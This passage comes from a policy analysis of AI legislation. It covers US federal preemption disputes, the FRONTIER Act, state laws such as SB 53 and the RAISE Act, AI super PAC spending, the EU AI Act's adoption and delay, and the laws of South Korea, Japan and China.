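| December 2025 | Congress leaves a similar ban out of the annual defense bill; President Donald Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
| March 2026 | The White House recommends a national law that would override state ones |
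| June 2026 | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a draft bill |
| July 2026 | They introduce a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | Reuters reports the terms of a draft that senators are negotiating |

The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united against preemption than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to the terms of the 2025 ban more than to the principle. She negotiated a compromise ban with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned it to protect a Tennessee law that stops people from using AI to copy musicians' voices. In March 2026 she released a federal framework that would override at least some state laws while keeping some of the states' consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

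The second attempt failed after organized groups opposed it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which credited the defeat to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The group was on the winning side and had reason to praise the campaign, but the coalition's breadth helps explain why Republican leaders could not keep their own members' support.

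New information did help produce a bill in 2026. In April, Anthropic, another leading AI company, announced Mythos, a model far better at attacking computer systems than earlier ones. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws, and that Trahan gave the Mythos announcement as her reason for joining him. Trump administration officials who had dismissed the risks began to discuss testing models before release.

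This is some of the best evidence in the AI record for the knowledge-deficit explanation. But politicians learned from Mythos that the danger was serious, not how to write a law about it. Congress could have copied rules from California's SB 53 nine months before the June draft. Bullock, who studies AI risk and supports federal regulation, found that the draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from that law.

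Narrower bills moved at very different speeds. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 letting victims of sexually explicit AI forgeries sue the people responsible, but that as of August a bill against deceptive AI images of election candidates had not moved past introduction. Detecting a forgery is about equally hard in both cases. Few people would defend the makers of sexual forgeries, whereas politicians and free-speech groups have a stake in rules about campaign material.

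### Lobbying in the states

Industry opposition also delayed and softened the state laws. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

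Both technical complexity and organized interests can explain that year's delay. The academics gave legislators reasons to require more disclosure from developers, and SB 53 drew on them. But SB 53 also left out the shutdown and audit requirements, which companies had fought, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A change in technical complexity does not explain these revisions, because the models had not become easier to understand in those six months.

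Colorado acted earliest, but it postponed its law after technology companies and other businesses lobbied for changes. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with a statement of his doubts, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to rewrite it, but the talks broke down largely over whether the company that built an AI system or the employer or bank that used it should be liable when the system discriminates. Legislators then changed only the starting date, moving it to the end of June 2026.

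### What do the federal negotiators disagree about?

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Negotiators on frontier AI keep returning to preemption, audits, liability, and the power to stop a model. All four involve some technical uncertainty, but to different degrees.

The dispute over preemption involves almost no technical complexity. It involves policy complexity, because people disagree about what a legal phrase means. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Bullock). Nobody could say exactly which laws this covered, because no earlier statute had used the phrase. Some commentators thought it covered only the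 frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly, and thought most AI safety groups would drop their opposition if the draft were clearly limited to those laws.

The FRONTIER Act addressed this objection seven weeks later. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from adding their own duties only on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting children. This removed much of the ambiguity, but the conflict remained. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, much of the industry wants a single national rule, while activists on both left and right want states to keep their power. Federal privacy bills have stalled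 over the same disagreement. The railroads' critics took the opposite position from today's activists, turning to Congress even more after the *Wabash* ruling of 1886 limited what states could do.

Audits pose a technical problem because nobody can reliably measure a model's catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed private organization to judge whether they were reducing that risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when there were no settled standards for judging nuclear reactors.

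The argument in Congress, however, is mostly about who should do the testing. Stan (2026), relaying the Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, calls this the main fight over the Senate draft. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Private auditors would spare the government the expense of building its own staff, but if the companies choose and pay them, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects Illinois's auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble, because the state's law does not let an agency write detailed rules against it.

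*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) assesses a proposal that would require a federal center to evaluate each model before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. An underfunded center might therefore leave some models unevaluated. The paper also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be quicker and more independent than creating a new auditing industry. Better measurements of risk would not settle these arguments, because they are about money and trust.

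Liability rules determine who pays after a disaster. The Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic harm. Companies care how far such a duty goes because their liability affects which safeguards are worth buying. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk reduces the expected loss by $5 million, more than its $4 million cost. But if the law caps the company's liability at $1 billion, the safeguard reduces the company's own expected loss by only $500,000, so the company has little financial reason to buy it.

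The 1 in 1,000 chance is the technical unknown. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the safeguard would not be worth its price to anyone. But whatever the chance, the cap would move nine-tenths of the loss from the company to its victims or the public. In 1957, Congress settled a similar question for nuclear power by picking a round number, without knowing the odds of an accident.

**The power to stop a model** combines the two kinds of dispute most evenly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This includes a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving a weapon, an attack or a loss of control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost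 a company $10 million a day. The Senate draft goes further and would let the government block certain unsafe models before release, subject to a challenge in federal court.

No one yet knows how to recognize an imminent catastrophe with much confidence, so officials with the power to stop AI models will make mistakes. They may stop a safe model, which hurts its developer and customers, or fail to stop a dangerous one, which hurts the public. The FRONTIER Act makes the secretary justify an order at a hearing, which shifts some of the risk from this uncertainty onto the public. Someone who feared catastrophe more than lost revenue would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. More research could reduce the number of mistakes, but legislators would still have to judge which kind is worse.

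Companies may also want a statute governing when the government can block a model, because it has already done so without one. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticized the lack of due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might prefer that procedure because its deadlines and the involvement of a judge would make the government's use of emergency power more predictable.

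### How much does uncertainty slow the drafting?

AI's technical complexity may plausibly be slowing Congress. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and let an official raise that threshold later, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law could miss them. Dickinson and Frazier warned about the opposite error. Drafters who don't know how the technology will develop cannot choose a threshold that will remain suitable.

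Revision also seems to have improved the bill. The June draft had 45 sections, on subjects from schools to labor statistics. Bullock complained that it protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law, and that a developer might be free to ignore an auditor's findings. The July bill had nine sections and would require an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the second in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

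But that took seven weeks. The sponsors also left the hardest details to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to set minimum standards for safety plans and auditors. Uncertainty can explain weeks or months of drafting, and it may explain why sensible legislators want an agency to set the specific standards. It is a weaker explanation for the three years between Altman's request and the first serious bipartisan draft.

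### Companies on both sides

The AI industry includes organized interests that oppose each other. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has given money to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have funded a campaign on the other side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to political committees and related groups ahead of the November 2026 elections. That total includes money for groups that were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

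The companies that favor regulation have a plausible commercial motive, which Stigler would have looked for. A developer that already publishes detailed safety plans loses little when the law requires them, and gains if its rivals have to do the same. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which complies with California's law by publishing a short, general plan. Tougher minimum standards would burden xAI more than Anthropic. But the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on the very largest developers, and an established firm trying to block competition would not design a law that spares newcomers. A company can also support a bill both because it sincerely fears the technology and because it would gain commercially.

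Much of the election spending came from super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman helped fund, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here’s how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

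| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | About $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
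| Montana 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None reported | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) reports. Bores's defeat is therefore not a clear warning to other legislators. In South Carolina, AI money may have hurt the candidate it was meant to help, since her opponent used it to call her "Data Center Darline". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

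Neither side's election record is strong evidence of its influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports regulation, won all six of its races, but a committee can get a perfect record by choosing likely winners. They also say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. The New York race fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that heavy lobbying spending by one side tends to prompt heavy spending by the other.

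The threat of spending could still influence legislators who are never targeted, and a count of election wins and losses would not show that influence. Both networks' allies are now active in state politics too. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes committees on both sides of the regulation debate trying to influence state races. If that continues, states may lose some of their speed advantage over Congress.

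The elections changed Congress far more than the AI committees did. Democrats won both chambers, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). The morning after the elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) predicted a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with compulsory testing and narrower preemption. By its count, Democrats would have 56 senators and need only four Republicans to end debate. They would also need the signature of the president, who ordered his lawyers to fight state AI laws, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the old Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again under Democratic committee chairs.

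## Why did the European Union legislate on AI early, and then reopen its law?

The European Union adopted the AI Act, a general statute on AI, in June 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, days before most of them were due to apply.

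| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Council of national ministers agrees its position | December 2022 | 20 |
| European Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | 26 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Parliament and Council sign the Act | June 2024 | 38 |

### An early start

Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law in 2019, shortly before she became president of the Commission. In *Accountability in AI*, Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) estimated that the EU was moving from general principles to proposed rules about twice as fast as it had on data protection.

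The Commission wanted a single law in place before member states passed 27 different ones. The same worry about the single market had led to the gene technology directives of 1990. The Commission also faced little opposition from European AI developers, because there were few large ones. Mistral AI, the French company that later became the best known, was founded only in April 2023.

American companies lobbied against the bill and changed it, but did not stop it. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, credits them with weakening safety obligations and winning exemptions for some of their products.

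### How much time did ChatGPT add?

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It had no separate rules for models without a single intended use, such as one that can write essays, computer code and legal letters. The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, made this gap obvious.

EU governments were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. Their ambassadors had approved a text on November 18 that would extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, and ministers confirmed it on December 6. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places this step just after the launch, which is correct for the ministers' vote, but the text was drafted earlier. Parliament went further in June 2023 and wanted developers of such models to assess and reduce risks and to disclose the copyrighted material they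 had used in training.

Parliament took six months longer than the Council to agree on a position. If general-purpose models caused that whole gap and the month of deadlock over them in late 2023, they added about seven months to a 38-month process. That estimate is probably too high, because members of Parliament had proposed more than 3,000 amendments before ChatGPT existed and were also divided over police use of facial recognition. ChatGPT may also have saved some time by making the law more urgent.

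An ordinary dispute over jurisdiction may have caused as much delay. Parliament's committees did not settle which of them should lead on the bill until December 2021, more than seven months after the proposal.

### Three governments and two start-ups

In November 2023 the negotiations nearly collapsed. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that France, Germany and Italy suddenly turned against binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting two hours early. Euractiv (2023) obtained the three governments' position paper, which proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first.

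The governments made a serious argument that regulators could concentrate on the uses of a model, because it has no obvious level of risk until someone uses it for something. Their opponents replied that a small company building a medical product on someone else's model can't repair the model's faults. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* compares such models to wholesale components in telecommunications. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) reported that on November 28, AI experts warned the German government against dropping the rules.

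Domestic companies had pressed for the change. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between the German developer Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked the government to regulate only the uses of models, and the government adopted that position. In France, Mistral, which had 22 employees, had access to the president's circle. In 2023 as a whole, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests.

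Meeting records show who had access but don't establish whose arguments worked, and both governments already wanted national AI champions. The most suggestive case is Cédric O, whom the same report calls Mistral's main lobbyist. As France's digital minister in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from America's. A year later he presumably understood AI at least as well, but he now represented a company. By then France also had a promising developer to protect, so he may have changed his mind for the country's sake as well as the company's.

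The resistance changed the law's content more than its timing. Four governments representing over 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. France, Germany and Italy had about 47 percent, so they needed only one ally, but they settled for concessions. Negotiators reached a deal within about a month of the breakdown. They had a deadline, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024. The deal required all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Only developers whose models used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training would automatically face further duties, such as testing for large-scale risks. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

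Groups on the other side also won some requirements. Authors, musicians and publishers got a rule requiring developers to publish a summary of their training material. Human rights campaigners got a requirement that public bodies and some companies assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it.

### What the EU postponed

The Act took effect in stages, and on November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to delay some of them in a bill called the "digital omnibus". Legislators signed the final version on July 8, 2026. It came into force on July 27, six days before most high-risk rules would have applied.

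| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
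| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | December 2026 |

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to apply once technical standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Legislators fixed those dates instead, so companies will get the full delay even if every standard is ready early. Postponing the rules took less than eight months, about a fifth of the time the EU needed to pass them.

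### Who was responsible for the late standards?

The Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, a maker of hiring software must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a technical standard would explain how to measure it. Companies that follow an officially recognized standard are presumed to comply with the law. Without those standards, the high-risk rules were harder and more expensive to follow, but not impossible, because companies may comply in other ways.

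The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus itself, gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and national governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Only the first reason has to do with knowledge, and only partly.

Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, were writing the standards at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. That target was already later than the date by which companies would have to comply. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

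Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, lists complexity first among the causes of delay in writing the AI Act's standards. He also cites requirements that no existing standard covered and the need for agreement in an unusually large committee. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries, who also fought over working methods and rules on participation. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail.

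The European Commission shares the blame. It requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had settled the law, and the first deadline came only ten months after they signed it. It could also have written substitute rules (common specifications). Karen Yeung, a law professor, urged it to do so in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. But the Commission told the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no such plan and might issue guidance instead. It had earlier denied responsibility for the standards process and its results, which the ombudsman found hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. In its reply, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the work, but not a duty to write the technical content.

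Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a later survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Neither count shows that anyone deliberately slowed the committee's work. Companies had reason to want standards quickly, because standards would protect them legally, but also to welcome a delay that might postpone the law.

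### Pressure from companies and Washington

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, although the standards had already missed their first deadline. Four months later it proposed the delay. In those four months the standards had fallen further behind schedule, President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for a pause on the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the Commission acted because the standards were late, which was its official reason, or because of the pressure.

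Late standards can explain why the omnibus delayed the high-risk dates, but not why legislators also loosened a duty to train staff in AI, gave mid-sized companies privileges meant for small ones, and took AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The machinery change suits European manufacturers, especially German ones. Banks also welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

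American pressure had less visible effect on the result. The rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers, so they would have been the obvious ones to postpone if that pressure had been decisive, but they stayed on schedule. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The Trump administration may still have made European leaders more willing to cut rules in general.

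The late standards were probably a real reason for some delay, and business pressure helps explain why the EU chose a long, fixed delay and added other concessions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the omnibus for postponing the high-risk rules, which she thinks are too demanding, without fixing them. If she is right, companies may ask for another postponement in 2027.

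### South Korea, Japan and China

| Place | Measure | Date | Type | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim rules on generative AI | July 2023 | Agency rules, not a statute | Internet regulator |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | December 2024 | General statute with small fines | Government, both main parties, companies seeking clear rules |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | General statute without penalties | Government and ruling party |

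China acted first because it did not need a new statute. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023 and final ones three months later, mainly to keep control over the information the public gets from chatbots. Companies and scholars still had some influence on the rules. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the final rules required only effective steps to make it more accurate. China's cabinet had planned a general AI law, but none had passed by the end of 2025.

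South Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, and they eventually merged 19 of them into one that combines support for the industry with duties for "high-impact" systems. Both main parties wanted the bill, and it passed during a constitutional crisis, less than two weeks after parliament had impeached the president. The law took effect in January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

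In early 2024, members of Japan's ruling party drafted a law with penalties for developers of the most advanced models. The government chose a milder one that promotes AI research and asks companies to cooperate, and parliament passed it three months after receiving the bill. Businesses had little reason to fight a law without penalties, so Japan's speed is not directly comparable with Europe's.

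Officials in all these places could read the same research and try similar models, yet their laws came at different times and differed even more in strictness. The United States had more of the world's leading AI researchers than any of the others, but it alone has neither a general AI statute nor national rules like China's. It also has the most AI companies that stand to lose from regulation.
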